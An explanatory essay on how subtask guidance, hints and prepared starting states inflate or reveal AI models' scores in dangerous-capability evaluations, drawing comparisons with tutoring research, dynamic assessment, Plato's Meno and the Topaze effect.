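# Subtask guidance and hints in tests of dangerous AI capabilities: what assisted scores reveal and when they overstate

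## What it means to help a model during a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects, which include cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and "unconstrained autonomy". Testers often help the model by breaking the task into smaller questions, giving hints, or starting the model partway through. The resulting scores are called assisted scores, and what they reveal about the model on its own depends on what the help contained.

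Take an invented case. An evaluator gives a model a folder of 400 office files and a locked archive, and asks for the code word inside the archive. The task has five steps:

1. Find the memo with the recipe for the password, which is an employee's surname followed by the date that employee joined.
2. Match the staff number in the memo to a surname in the staff list.
3. Find the joining date in the payroll records.
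4. Put surname and date together in the right format and open the archive.
5. Decode the scrambled text inside and report the code word.

Without help, the model tries a few dozen common passwords and gives up. The evaluator then asks it five questions in order, starting with "Which memo contains the recipe for the password?", and the model answers all five correctly.

Two explanations fit both transcripts. The model may have been capable of every step but taken a wrong approach when given the bare request. In that case, a user with a better prompt and a few hours would have obtained the code word, and the outright failure was false reassurance. Or the evaluator may have done the hard part, since asking the opening question requires already knowing that a recipe exists and that it is in a memo, and only clerical work remains after that. In that case, the guided pass is a false alarm.

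### Why evaluators help at all

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, software or further training. Under-elicitation means testing a model so poorly that its score falls well below what it can do. Evaluators have good reason to worry about this. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points to numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

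A failure alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Many developers give no such explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies and found elicitation methods reported for only three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

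*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* adds that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. This reasoning is sound when the model produced the behaviour itself, but not when the score was assisted. A guided pass on the archive task is not a lower bound on what the model would achieve on an unguided run, meaning an attempt at the whole task with no task-specific help.

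### Two meanings of "scaffolding"

Much of the confusion here comes from the word "scaffold". In AI engineering, a scaffold, or agent scaffold, is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning. A command line and a notes file are parts of the scaffold. The same software works for the archive task and many others, and a real attacker could install it too.

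Teachers use the word "scaffolding" differently, to mean temporary help that is fitted to a learner and gradually withdrawn as the learner improves. This withdrawal, called fading, lets the teacher see what the learner can do without help. The five questions about the archive resemble this kind of scaffolding, except that the evaluator never withdrew them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, distinguishes general from task-specific help in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation. If a model fails because it lacks today's date or an explanation of how its tools work, adding the same text to the start of every prompt would fix the problem. METR calls such a failure "spurious" and wants it fixed before anyone counts the score. If the model fails because it lacks a hint that applies only to particular tasks, METR calls the failure "real" and leaves it in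 the score if it occurs in the final test. By this standard, the evaluator may tell the model how to open archives from the command line but may not mention the memo.

Some advice falls in between. "Search the folder before you start guessing" would help with the archive and many other puzzles, but would waste time on others. METR calls such fixes "tradeoffs", meaning that they work on one set of tasks but may do harm on another. METR based its guidelines on experience rather than experiment, called them informed guesses, and had not confirmed that the types of failure form natural clusters.

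Published work has since mixed the two senses of "scaffold". *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which tested whether AI agents could choose training data for another model, uses the word for written instructions of varying strength. Light scaffolds, which made agents aware of more approaches, led to broader plans but did not reliably change what the agents carried out. Heavy scaffolds made them adapt methods from published papers, which could lead to better results. The paper concludes that open-ended instructions and paper-based protocols "answer different scientific questions". Open-ended instructions test whether an agent can find a method, while paper-based protocols test whether it can make a known one work.

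### Three uses of subtasks

Evaluators also use a list of steps in quite different ways, and the phrase "we broke the task into subtasks" covers all of them.

When the evaluator uses the list of steps only for scoring, the model never sees it. The model attempts the task unguided and earns partial credit for each marked point of progress, called a milestone. A model that finds the memo and the surname and then stalls scores two out of five. This scoring gives the model no help, but a reader can still mistake two fifths of the steps for two fifths of the ability.

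Subtask guidance gives the model an ordered list of smaller questions that lead to the solution. This changes the run, because the model has a plan it did not make and works on one narrow question at a time instead of deciding what to ask next.

A prepared state is a starting position in which someone has already done the earlier steps. For example, the evaluator might open the archive, leave the scrambled text on the screen, and test only the decoding. Even if the model gets no verbal hints, it receives four steps of finished work and avoids any false trails it would have followed during them. Prepared states help evaluators find out which step a model fails, because a model that would have failed at the memo can still show whether it can decode the text.

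A test can combine these kinds of help. For example, an evaluator might ask five questions in order and supply the correct answer whenever the model gets one wrong. The sequence of questions provides guidance, and the corrections give the model a prepared state for the next step.

### What the help contains

Two sets of subtask questions can look alike but give away very different amounts. A model given the steps in order, such as "find out how the password was formed, then collect the parts, then open the archive", knows what to do next but still has to do each step itself. Providing a finished plan like this is task-specific help. UK AISI's list of general techniques includes prompts that encourage a model to break a task down for itself. Telling a model to make its own plan is ordinary elicitation, because the same instruction suits any task.

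Giving the model answers to earlier steps is a stronger form of help. If the evaluator supplies the surname, the model can no longer fail the test by not finding it.

Help can also consist of telling the model where to look. "The recipe is in the facilities memo from March" may seem like a minor hint because it is short and contains no plan or password, but it narrows the search from 400 files to one. In tasks where the search is most of the difficulty, a pointer of a dozen words can help more than a page of advice on method.

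A single question can give all three kinds of help. "What surname does the staff list give for number 4471?" sets the next step, reveals the staff number that the model should have found in the memo, and names the file to open. An evaluator who wrote this question might still honestly report having given the model no answers.

### Multiplying the steps

Step-by-step success is a poor guide to success on the whole task, and simple arithmetic shows why. The end-to-end score is the success rate on the whole task from its beginning, without prepared states. Let $s_i$ be the chance that the model completes step $i$ once it has completed all the steps before it. Then for a chain of $n$ steps

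$$P(\text{whole task}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n .$$

If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes a five-step task $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time and a ten-step task $0.9^{10} = 35\%$ of the time. To complete the ten-step task 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

This rule assumes that only one route leads to the goal. If the model could also crack the archive by trying millions of passwords, the product would be too low. The rule also assumes no retries. A second independent attempt at each step would raise the five-step figure from 59% to 95%, provided the model can tell when a step has failed.

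The third assumption, that the step rates hold in sequence, is the easiest to overlook. Evaluators often measure each step from a clean prepared state. In a long run, the model works among its own half-right notes and abandoned attempts, which may lower its success rate. Failures may also cluster in certain versions of the task. Suppose the 90% is an average over many versions of the archive task, and the model either always or never manages a given step in a given version. If it fails every step in the same tenth of versions, it completes 90% of them from end to end. If it fails each step in a different tenth, it completes 50%. Multiplying the five averages gives 59% in both cases.

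The rule also shows how much one hard step can distort an assisted score. Say that the model finds the memo only 10% of the time and manages each of the other steps 90% of the time. Depending on how the evaluator uses the subtasks, the same model earns any of these scores:

| What the evaluator measures | Score |
|---|---|
| Unguided run, whole task completed | 7% |
| Unguided run, average share of the five steps completed | 8% |
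| Whole task completed after a start with the memo in hand | 66% |
| Average success over five separate tests, one per step, each from a prepared state | 74% |

Every figure is correct, but a reader who saw only the last one would think the model nearly always opens the archive, even though it fails more than nine times in ten without help.

### Revealed or induced

In the table, the help clearly replaced a step. Often it is harder to tell whether help reveals an ability or supplies one, because language models can learn from an explanation in the prompt. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of this problem in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. In their example, a model that can add is given an exhaustive explanation, with worked demonstrations, of how to multiply by means of additions. They held that when the model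 then multiplies, it is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability to multiply or induced one, and that evaluators who miss the distinction will overestimate models by crediting them with abilities they picked up during the test. UK AISI's description of elicitation experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities covers both possibilities, since enhancing an ability means adding to it.

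Anwar and colleagues suggested that information theory might help, and later work took that path. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the observation that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same if one compares only behaviour. Their measure applies to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. Before the model trains on each example, one records how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer given the model's current prediction; a confident correct prediction costs few bits, a surprise costs many. One adds these up over all $n$ examples and subtracts what $n$ fresh examples would cost under the final model:

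$$\text{EDL} = (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n) - n\,\bar{c}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the model's loss on the correct answer to example $i$ just before training on that example, and $\bar{c}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. The difference is the information the model learned that carries over to new cases. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap.

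These results make it plausible that a tiny push "revealed" a skill whenever it yields a large gain, but they do not apply directly to hints. Picking out one file among 400 takes fewer than nine bits, and in the archive task those bits are most of the solution. They would also be useless on any other task, whereas excess description length counts only information that generalises. The size of a hint therefore does not show whether it unlocked a skill or simply gave the answer.

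Anwar and colleagues asked a related question about how much of a result should be credited to a model when it works with tools or other systems. They mention the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each partner adds over every order in which the partners could join. In the archive task, the model alone achieves 7%, the hint alone nothing, and the two together 66%, so the rule assigns about 36 points to the model and 30 to the hint. This divides the credit fairly but doesn't help assess risk, which depends on whether an attacker can find the memo. The relevant score is 66% if they can and 7% if they cannot. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accordingly requires its signatories to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers they have in mind could.

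## Tutoring and graded prompts in educational research

Educational psychologists have long had to judge how much of an assisted success is the learner's own. Much of their vocabulary goes back to *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), a study in which a tutor taught 30 children aged three, four and five to build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The children had to find matching blocks, join them into pairs, join the pairs into layers and stack the layers. It was hard for them to plan ahead because the logic of the design becomes clear only near the end.

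The tutor let the child do as much as possible. She tried verbal help first, used her hands only when words failed, and chose her next step based on what the child had just managed or failed to do. Wood and colleagues counted a join as unassisted if the child had picked out the blocks, and as assisted if the tutor had handed over the blocks or pointed to them, even though the child then fitted them together. By this standard, the five-year-olds did most of their building unassisted and the three-year-olds very little. This strict standard suits a task where choosing the pieces is much of the difficulty. In the archive task, it would count the decoding as assisted whenever someone had put the scrambled text on the screen for the model.

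Wood and colleagues also sorted what the tutor did into six functions. She got the child interested, kept the child working towards the goal and eased frustration, none of which gave the child information about pyramids. The counterpart in an AI test would be a message such as "you have time left, keep going", which suits any task. The other three functions gave help specific to the task. The tutor simplified it so that the child had fewer steps to manage, pointed out where a construction differed from the correct one, and demonstrated how to do it. Later researchers call one part of this specific help "structuring", another name for subtask guidance. *Fading distributed scaffolds*, a paper on science teaching, describes structuring as breaking a complex task into the steps needed to complete it.

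In 1978 David Wood and two colleagues turned the tutor's habit of giving more help after a failure and less after a success into a rule. They compared it with three less responsive ways of teaching, with eight children in each group, and reported enormous benefits. The rule shaped teacher training for decades. Nienke Smit and colleagues at Utrecht University registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, repeated the experiment with 285 children, and published the result in 2025. Hendrick reports in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that children whose tutors followed the rule did no better than children who got demonstrations, spoken instructions or an alternation of minimal and maximal help. The other three groups performed much as they had in 1978. Only the original eight children taught under the rule stood out, and they had attempted the task far more often than their successors,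 which could be chance in such a small group.

The replication undermines one rule for giving help, but leaves open whether help works at all. It also exposed two difficulties that any tester who helps interactively will face. First, even trained tutors followed the protocol only 68.9% of the time, about the same as in 1978. Second, the rule requires a ranking of help from weak to strong, with general encouragement at the bottom and physical demonstration at the top. Hendrick doubts that such a ranking exists, because a tutor who dictates every move in words may control more than one who gestures towards the right block. Smit told him that well-intended help is sometimes control rather than help.

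### What Vygotsky claimed for assisted performance

Readers soon connected the blocks study with the ideas of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who had died in 1934 and whose essays reached a wide English-speaking audience in 1978. Vygotsky proposed testing children twice, once alone and once with help, and called the distance between the two levels the zone of proximal development. In his best-known illustration, two ten-year-olds working alone solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old. With help, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but on Vygotsky's account one has a zone of four years and the other a zone of one, and a teacher who knew this would teach them differently. Pea (2004) notes in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* that Vygotsky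 considered the assisted level more relevant to instruction than the unassisted one.

Vygotsky had several kinds of help in mind. A tester might demonstrate the whole solution and ask the child to repeat it, start the solution and let the child finish, or ask leading questions. He argued that repeating a demonstration shows more than an ability to copy, because there are limits to what a child can copy. A child struggling with arithmetic may grasp a solution as soon as the teacher works it on the board, but would get nothing from watching the teacher solve a problem in higher mathematics, however often the child imitated it. If help works only on a learner who is nearly ready, then success with help is evidence of that readiness.

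Vygotsky's reply works better for some kinds of help than for others. A child who is shown how to do long division must still follow the demonstration and apply it to other numbers, while a child who is told that the answer is 14 only has to hear it. His argument therefore depends on the help leaving the child real work to do, and he gave no way to measure how much.

Vygotsky's claim was also a prediction that children will be able to do alone tomorrow what they can do with help today. A tester who uses assisted performance to estimate what someone can do alone today is applying the idea in a way he did not propose. In his own illustration, both children still perform at the level of an eight-year-old when they work without help.

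### A fixed ladder of hints

Ann Brown, Joseph Campione and Roberta Ferrara turned Vygotsky's proposal into a test with a numerical score. Psychologists call the general approach dynamic assessment. Fuchs, Compton and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Assessment of Algebraic Learning in Predicting Third Graders' Development*, define it as helping students to learn a task and using their responsiveness to the instruction as a measure of learning potential. Ordinary tests, which offer no help, are "static" in this vocabulary. In the version that Brown and her colleagues developed, the graduated-prompt method, the tester doesn't improvise the help as the tutor with the blocks did. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

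1. The child tries the problems alone, which gives an unassisted starting level.
2. The child tries a new problem. After a failure or a long pause, the tester reads out the first hint from a prepared list. The list runs from very general hints to very specific ones, and the last hint gives the solution.
3. The tester reads out one hint at a time and stops as soon as the child solves the problem. The number of hints is the score for that problem, and a low number is good.
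4. The child works through more problems of the same type until able to solve them without hints.
5. The child then gets transfer problems, which use the same principle in a changed form, and works on them without help.

Brown and her colleagues used puzzles such as letter series. In an invented example, the child sees C P D Q E R and must supply the next four letters, which are F S G T because two alphabetical runs alternate. A ladder of hints might begin with "Have you seen a problem like this before?", followed by "Read the letters aloud and listen for a pattern" and "Look at every other letter". The fourth hint would point to C, D and E, the fifth would supply the F, and the sixth would give all four letters. Two children who both fail the problem alone might need different amounts of help, with one solving it after the second hint and the other after the fifth. To measure transfer, the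 tester might then use a series in which one run goes backwards, or a series that interleaves three runs.

Every child who works through the whole sequence of hints reaches the right answer, so only the number of hints needed distinguishes one child from another. Reports of assisted scores for AI models often give the success rate but omit how much help the model received. Because the hints have fixed wording, two testers who use the same list give the same help, which makes their scores comparable, unlike the judgements of two tutors who improvise.

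The hint count is still flawed because it treats all hints as equal. In the letter series, the first two hints tell the child almost nothing, and the third gives away the structure of the puzzle. The third hint therefore helps much more than the second, but each changes the score by one point. Hendrick's doubt about ranking help also applies here, since the order of the hints reflects their designer's view of what makes the problem hard. A child who had trouble reading the letters, but not with the pattern, would go through several hints without getting any useful help.

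Transfer problems also help testers distinguish understanding from memorisation. A child can reach the end of step 4 by memorising a trick, such as "write the next letter of each run", but will then get stuck when one run goes backwards. A child who has understood the principle may be able to adapt it. Solving the changed problem without help is therefore better evidence of what the child learned from the hints than any number of successes on the original type.

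### Do hint counts predict anything?

A hint count is useful to a school only if it adds information that an ordinary test does not provide. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of this question in 2008 and found that static and dynamic scores correlated about equally well with later achievement. When researchers used both scores in the same statistical prediction, however, the dynamic score explained additional differences between children in later mathematics, reading, writing, nonverbal reasoning and awareness of the sounds in words.

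These two findings may seem to conflict, but a standard formula reconciles them. Let $r_s$ be the correlation of the static score with later achievement, $r_d$ that of the dynamic score, and $r_{sd}$ the correlation between the two scores. The share of later differences that both scores explain together is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_s^2 + r_d^2 - 2\,r_s\,r_d\,r_{sd}}{1 - r_{sd}^2}.$$

Suppose that the score a school already has and a dynamic score, from a test given with hints, each correlate 0.5 with later achievement, so either alone explains 25% of the differences between children. If the two scores correlate 0.9 with each other, they explain 26% together, so the hours spent on hints add only about 1 percentage point. If they correlate 0.6, they explain 31% together. The dynamic score predicts achievement equally well in both cases, but it adds more in the second because it overlaps less with the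 existing score.

In studies of reading, dynamic tests have typically explained a further 1–9% of the variance in later fluency beyond what static tests explain. For later reading comprehension, dynamic tests of morphological awareness, a child's grasp of how prefixes, roots and endings build words, have added between 4% and 33.4%. One dynamic test of decoding, the skill of turning print into sounds, added 1%. Dynamic tests therefore do improve prediction, usually modestly, but the gain varies greatly with the skill being tested.

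Fuchs and colleagues followed 122 third-graders through a school year. In the autumn they measured the children's language, nonverbal reasoning, attention, calculation and skill at word problems. They also taught the children some simple algebra with graded help, and gave each child a "dynamic" score for how readily they learned it. In the spring the children were tested on word problems. The type of classroom teaching they had received was enough to account for their results on problems that closely resembled the lessons, but the dynamic score helped predict performance on problems that were less similar. This fits Vygotsky's view that assisted performance indicates how well someone will learn something new.

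Dynamic tests seem most useful when a static test is so hard that nearly every child scores zero, which testers call a floor effect. The scores then can't distinguish a child who almost had the answer from one who had no idea, but the number of hints each child needs can. An evaluator whose models all score zero on a hard cyber task has the same reason to try hints. Advocates also recommend dynamic tests for children whose language or cultural background leads ordinary tests to underestimate them, although the studies of reading did not examine whether dynamic tests predict well for those children in particular.

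Despite this record, few schools use dynamic tests. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) attributes the limited uptake to a belief that they take too much time and labour. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, raise the more basic problem that researchers have treated "learning ability", "trainability", "cognitive modifiability" and "learning potential" as synonyms, when each may be a different thing that needs its own kind of validation. Researchers can check a measure of trainability by training people and seeing who improves. That check would not show whether the measure also captures a present ability that an ordinary test missed, which is what AI evaluators usually want to measure.

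### Taking the help away

The term "fading" seems to come from a 1989 passage in which Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman described how a master gradually does less of the work until the apprentice carries out the whole skill. Pea argues that fading is part of the definition of scaffolding. Without fading, he says, the result is "distributed intelligence", his term for an achievement that belongs jointly to a person, their tools and the other people involved.

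Pea commented on four articles about software for teaching science and found no evidence in any of them about what students could do once the software was gone. One program had students investigate finches on the Galápagos Islands. Its menus made them choose, as a biologist would, between following the birds through time and comparing groups of birds at one moment, so their reports were structured like good biology. Pea wanted to know whether students would still draw this distinction without the menus. He compared this worry to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading subtle cues from its owner. Human helpers can also supply answers unwittingly. Pea added that anyone who says support enabled a learner to do something needs independent evidence that the learner could not do it without the support, a condition that tests of assisted performance often neglect.

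Pea argued that whether help should fade depends on whether people can count on keeping it. Nobody expects people to reach the upper floors of a building without stairs, or climate scientists to work without their visualisation software. If access to the support is secure, the performance to study is that of the person with the tool. If the person may lose access, someone has to weigh that risk against the effort of learning to manage without it.

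In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson had already named the distinction Pea drew. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person is using it, and effects *of* a technology are the changes that remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks, which is an effect with the metronome, or may keep better time after months of practice with it, which is an effect of the metronome. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement with the technology, so a tool that does the person's thinking may produce no lasting change.

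Much of the disagreement over assisted scores is about which of these effects a test should measure. A real user would also have an agent scaffold, but no attacker could count on a hint from the person who wrote the task. A score obtained with such a hint measures what the model and the task author can do together.

### Whether fading helps learners

Teachers fade help partly because they believe that fading improves learning. Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have tested this belief for computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They measure the benefit as $g$, the difference between the average scores of the groups with and without scaffolding, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) found an average benefit of 0.53.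 Contrary to the theory, studies with no fading showed larger benefits than studies with fixed fading, in which the software withdraws help on a schedule regardless of how the student is doing. Whether and how the help faded explained 30% of the variation in results.

Belland, Walker and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, pooled 35 studies and found that fixed schedules for adjusting help also did worse than software that added or removed help according to the student's performance. At the time, the results suggested that fading, the gradual removal of help, works when it responds to the student's performance but does harm on a fixed schedule.

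A much larger analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), did not support this. It covered 144 experimental studies with 333 outcomes. The average benefit was 0.46 standard deviations, which would put the typical student with scaffolding ahead of about 68% of those without it. The benefit did not vary with whether the help changed over time or what rule governed the change, and it was much the same for subject-specific and general help. The larger analysis deserves more weight, and its results suggest that designers of teaching software can keep the help in place without much loss to learning.

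The meta-analyses tested whether fading, the gradual removal of support, makes students learn more. Whatever the answer, evaluators still need to withdraw help, because they want to see what a model can do without it. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, on AI coaching for people who write in a second language, distinguishes fading from maintenance, which is what learners can sustain once support is unavailable. Evaluators need to measure maintenance, and can do so by removing all the help at once.

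### Guidance that hinders the skilled

Help can also make a learner look less able than they are. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed experiments on teaching techniques that reduce the load on working memory, the small amount of material a person can hold in mind at once. They found that techniques that are highly effective with beginners can lose their effect on more experienced learners and even make them perform worse.

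A worked example can help a beginner but burden an experienced student. A beginner solving an algebra equation has to search for a method while keeping track of intermediate results. A page that sets out each step removes the search, so the student can concentrate on understanding. An experienced student who already has a method must read the one on the page, compare it with the familiar one and reconcile the two, which takes attention away from solving the equation.

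Guidance can lower a learner's performance, so failure with guidance does not show that the learner would fail without it. A list of subtasks sets out one person's route to the solution, and a solver with a better route may lose time or accuracy by following the list. Sweller and colleagues attribute this effect to human working memory. That explanation may not apply to a language model, so their results do not show that guidance harms capable models. They do give evaluators a reason to run the unguided test even after a model fails the guided one.

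### Where the comparison with models breaks

In every study described here, the help could change the learner. A child who hears "look at every other letter" may remember it the next day, and the tester can't undo that. Brown and her colleagues therefore needed transfer problems, because repeating a problem the child had already solved with hints would test little more than memory.

A language model differs from a student because its abilities are stored in its weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in an ordinary test. A hint changes only the context, which is the text the model has in front of it. Within one conversation, the model may use the hint on later problems and appear to have learned something, as in Anwar and colleagues' multiplication example. When the evaluator opens a new conversation, the hint is gone and the model is unchanged. In Salomon and colleagues'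 terms, hints to a model have effects *with* but no effects *of*.

Fading therefore doesn't transfer straightforwardly to models. Suppose an evaluator gives a model five hints on one task, three on the next and none on the third, all in one conversation. The third task looks unassisted, but the model can still use the eight earlier hints because they are in its context. A child would at least have had to learn the hints. To see what the model does without help, the evaluator has to do an unguided run with an empty context.

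Because the model's weights are fixed, an evaluator can also run an experiment that is impossible with children. The evaluator can give the same task to a hundred fresh copies of the model with no hint, to another hundred with the first hint, to another hundred with the first two, and so on. Each group starts from the same state, so any difference between their success rates beyond chance comes from the added hint. If success jumps from 7% to 66% at the third hint, the evaluator knows which piece of information the model lacked and can ask whether a real user would have had it. A teacher has to infer this from one child who has already heard the first two hints. Researchers have since built a scaffolding measure specifically for language models, but even a simple count of successes would provide the evidence of unaided failure that Pea demanded.

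Vygotsky considered a wide gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help a promising sign, because the child will go on learning. A model with fixed weights will need the same hint next month. Partial exceptions arise when an agent saves notes that it reads in later sessions, or when a developer trains the next model on records of assisted runs. In the second case, needing only a small hint might be an early sign of what a successor will do alone. The research on children can't settle whether it is, because the children whose hint counts predicted their later marks were at school in the months between.

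## When the helper supplies the answer: Meno, the Topaze effect and facilitated communication

A graduated-prompt test counts the hints a learner receives. Without that count, a helper can supply most of an answer and sincerely believe that the learner produced it. The best-known early example is the geometry lesson in Plato's Meno.

### Plato's geometry lesson

Plato probably wrote the *Meno*, a fictional conversation, about 385 BC, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Plato: Meno*. Meno, a young aristocrat, objects that people cannot search for something they don't know, because they would not recognise it if they found it. Socrates replies that what we call learning is the soul recollecting what it already knows. To prove this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and promises to question him without teaching him anything.

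The problem is to find the side of a square with twice the area of a given square. The lesson goes like this:

1. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet. The boy works out that its area is four square feet and that a square twice as large would have eight. When Socrates asks how long the side of the larger square is, the boy answers that it must be double, which would be four feet.
2. Socrates draws the square with four-foot sides. The boy sees that its area is sixteen, four times the original.
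3. The boy tries three feet. Socrates has him multiply three by three, which gives nine, and the boy admits that he doesn't know the answer.
4. Socrates fits four copies of the original square together and draws a line across each from corner to corner. The four lines enclose a tilted square. He leads the boy to see that it contains four halves of the small squares, while the original contains two. Its area is therefore eight, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

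"Were not all these answers given out of his own head?" Socrates asks, and Meno agrees that they were.

The boy contributed some arithmetic, but Socrates drew the diagonals, which was the step that solved the problem. The boy could not have found the answer by guessing more lengths, because the side is $\sqrt{8}$ feet, about 2.83, which no fraction expresses exactly. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the boy gives eighteen replies in the last part of the lesson. Eleven are some form of agreement, five are small numbers, and one points to a line already on the drawing. The other is "I do not understand," his reply when Socrates asks him to work out the size of the tilted square for himself. Socrates then asks four easier questions before returning to that one.

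In the encyclopedia's more charitable interpretation of the lesson, Socrates brings the boy to recognise that his own true beliefs already imply the answer. That may be right, but a person can hold every premise of a proof and still be unable to find the proof. Similarly, the model in the archive task could read a memo and look up a surname but never came up with the idea of searching for a recipe.

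Socrates did not claim that the boy fully knew the matter. He said the boy's new notions were "as in a dream", and that the boy would know the matter as well as anyone only after being asked the same questions often and in different forms. Socrates was in effect proposing a further test, which he did not carry out.

### The lesson repeated with modern students

Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, carried out such a test. They turned the dialogue into a script of 50 questions and took 58 Argentinian high-school and college students through it. Battro (2012), in *Neurosciences and the human person*, describes the procedure, which he helped to design. Each student worked one-to-one with an experimenter, using pen and paper. The experimenter gave Socrates' correction only if the student made exactly the same error as the boy in the dialogue.

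All 58 students gave the same answers as the boy on 28 of the questions, more than half of the total. The vast majority also made the same mistakes as the boy, although they could have named any length. Goldin and colleagues took this as evidence that human intuitions about geometry have persisted for 24 centuries. The agreement is also a reason to distrust the answers as a measure of ability, because answers that every student gives can't distinguish those who understand from those who don't.

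After the students had followed the argument to the diagonal, the experimenter asked them to double a square of a different size, and almost half failed. *Socratic method tested* (2011), a blog post on the study's relevance to law teaching, quotes failure rates of 57.1% for adolescents and 32.4% for adults. If all 58 students attempted the problem, those percentages can only mean that 12 of 21 adolescents and 12 of 37 adults failed, or 41% overall.

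The post objects that the students had no chance to practise. A Socratic teacher could have returned the next day with another square, so the result shows only that one lesson is often not enough. This is a fair defence of the teaching method, but the finding is still worrying for a tester, because the guided answers were nearly perfect even though about two in five students could not do the task.

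Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, repeated the lesson in a classroom and added a control group. At a summer science camp, 41 teenagers answered 23 of the questions in writing during a 40-minute lesson. Another 40, at a second camp, did a quiet activity instead. Of those who had the lesson, 78% followed it successfully to its last question. Of that 78%, 57% could then double a square on their own, and nobody in the control group could.

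The teenagers also attempted four other problems that involve the diagonal, such as drawing a square with half the area. Those who had doubled the square alone got 63% of these right. Those who had followed the lesson but could not double the square got 17%, and the control group got 11%. The difference between these last two groups could be chance. Goldin and colleagues concluded that a test that stopped where Socrates stopped would have passed 78% of the class, and that one more question, asked straight after the lesson, could show the teacher which students needed more help.

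The control group is also evidence against Socrates' claim that the boy already had the knowledge. None of the 40 could double a square without the lesson, so the students who succeeded afterwards had gained something from it. Repeating a task without help therefore shows what a person can do now, but not what they could have done before the help. For a language model, an unguided run in a fresh conversation shows both. In the archive task, an evaluator could build a second archive with a different password recipe and give it to a fresh copy of the model without the five questions.

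### The Topaze effect

When the boy in the *Meno* failed to understand, Socrates asked something easier. In *Les « effets » du « contrat didactique »* (1983), Guy Brousseau, a French researcher in mathematics education, described what happens when a teacher keeps doing this. He took his example from Marcel Pagnol's play *Topaze*, in which a schoolmaster dictates a sentence to a pupil. The sentence begins "Des moutons étaient en sûreté", meaning "Some sheep were safe". The plural endings *-s* in *moutons* and *-ent* in *étaient* are normally silent, so the pupil has to supply them from grammar.

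Topaze looks over the pupil's shoulder and starts to pronounce the silent letters, saying "moutonsse" and then "étai-eunnt". He explains that there was not just one "moutonne" but several "moutonsse", and the pupil stares at him, lost. Brousseau's *Theory of didactical situations in mathematics* (2002) includes an English equivalent from its translator, in which the teacher dictates "Te-woo lambs" to a pupil who can't spell "two".

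If the pupil had then written the *s*, his page would have looked like that of a pupil who knew the grammar. But he would only have been writing down a sound, because Topaze had turned a spelling problem into a phonetic one. Brousseau called it the Topaze effect when a teacher, trying to get the right answer, removes from the questions the knowledge they were meant to test. The teacher may crudely dictate the answer or, more subtly, hide it in a code that the pupil can already read. In the subtler form, the pupil responds correctly without the target knowledge, and both save face.

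Brousseau thought this could happen to any teacher in any subject, and he did not blame bad teaching. Teachers are obliged to help a pupil who fails but are unwilling to give the answer outright, so they start from the answer they want and look for questions that will produce it. Evaluators who worry about under-elicitation are under similar pressure. They have the solution in their notes and a good reason to want the model to succeed, so one more hint always seems justified.

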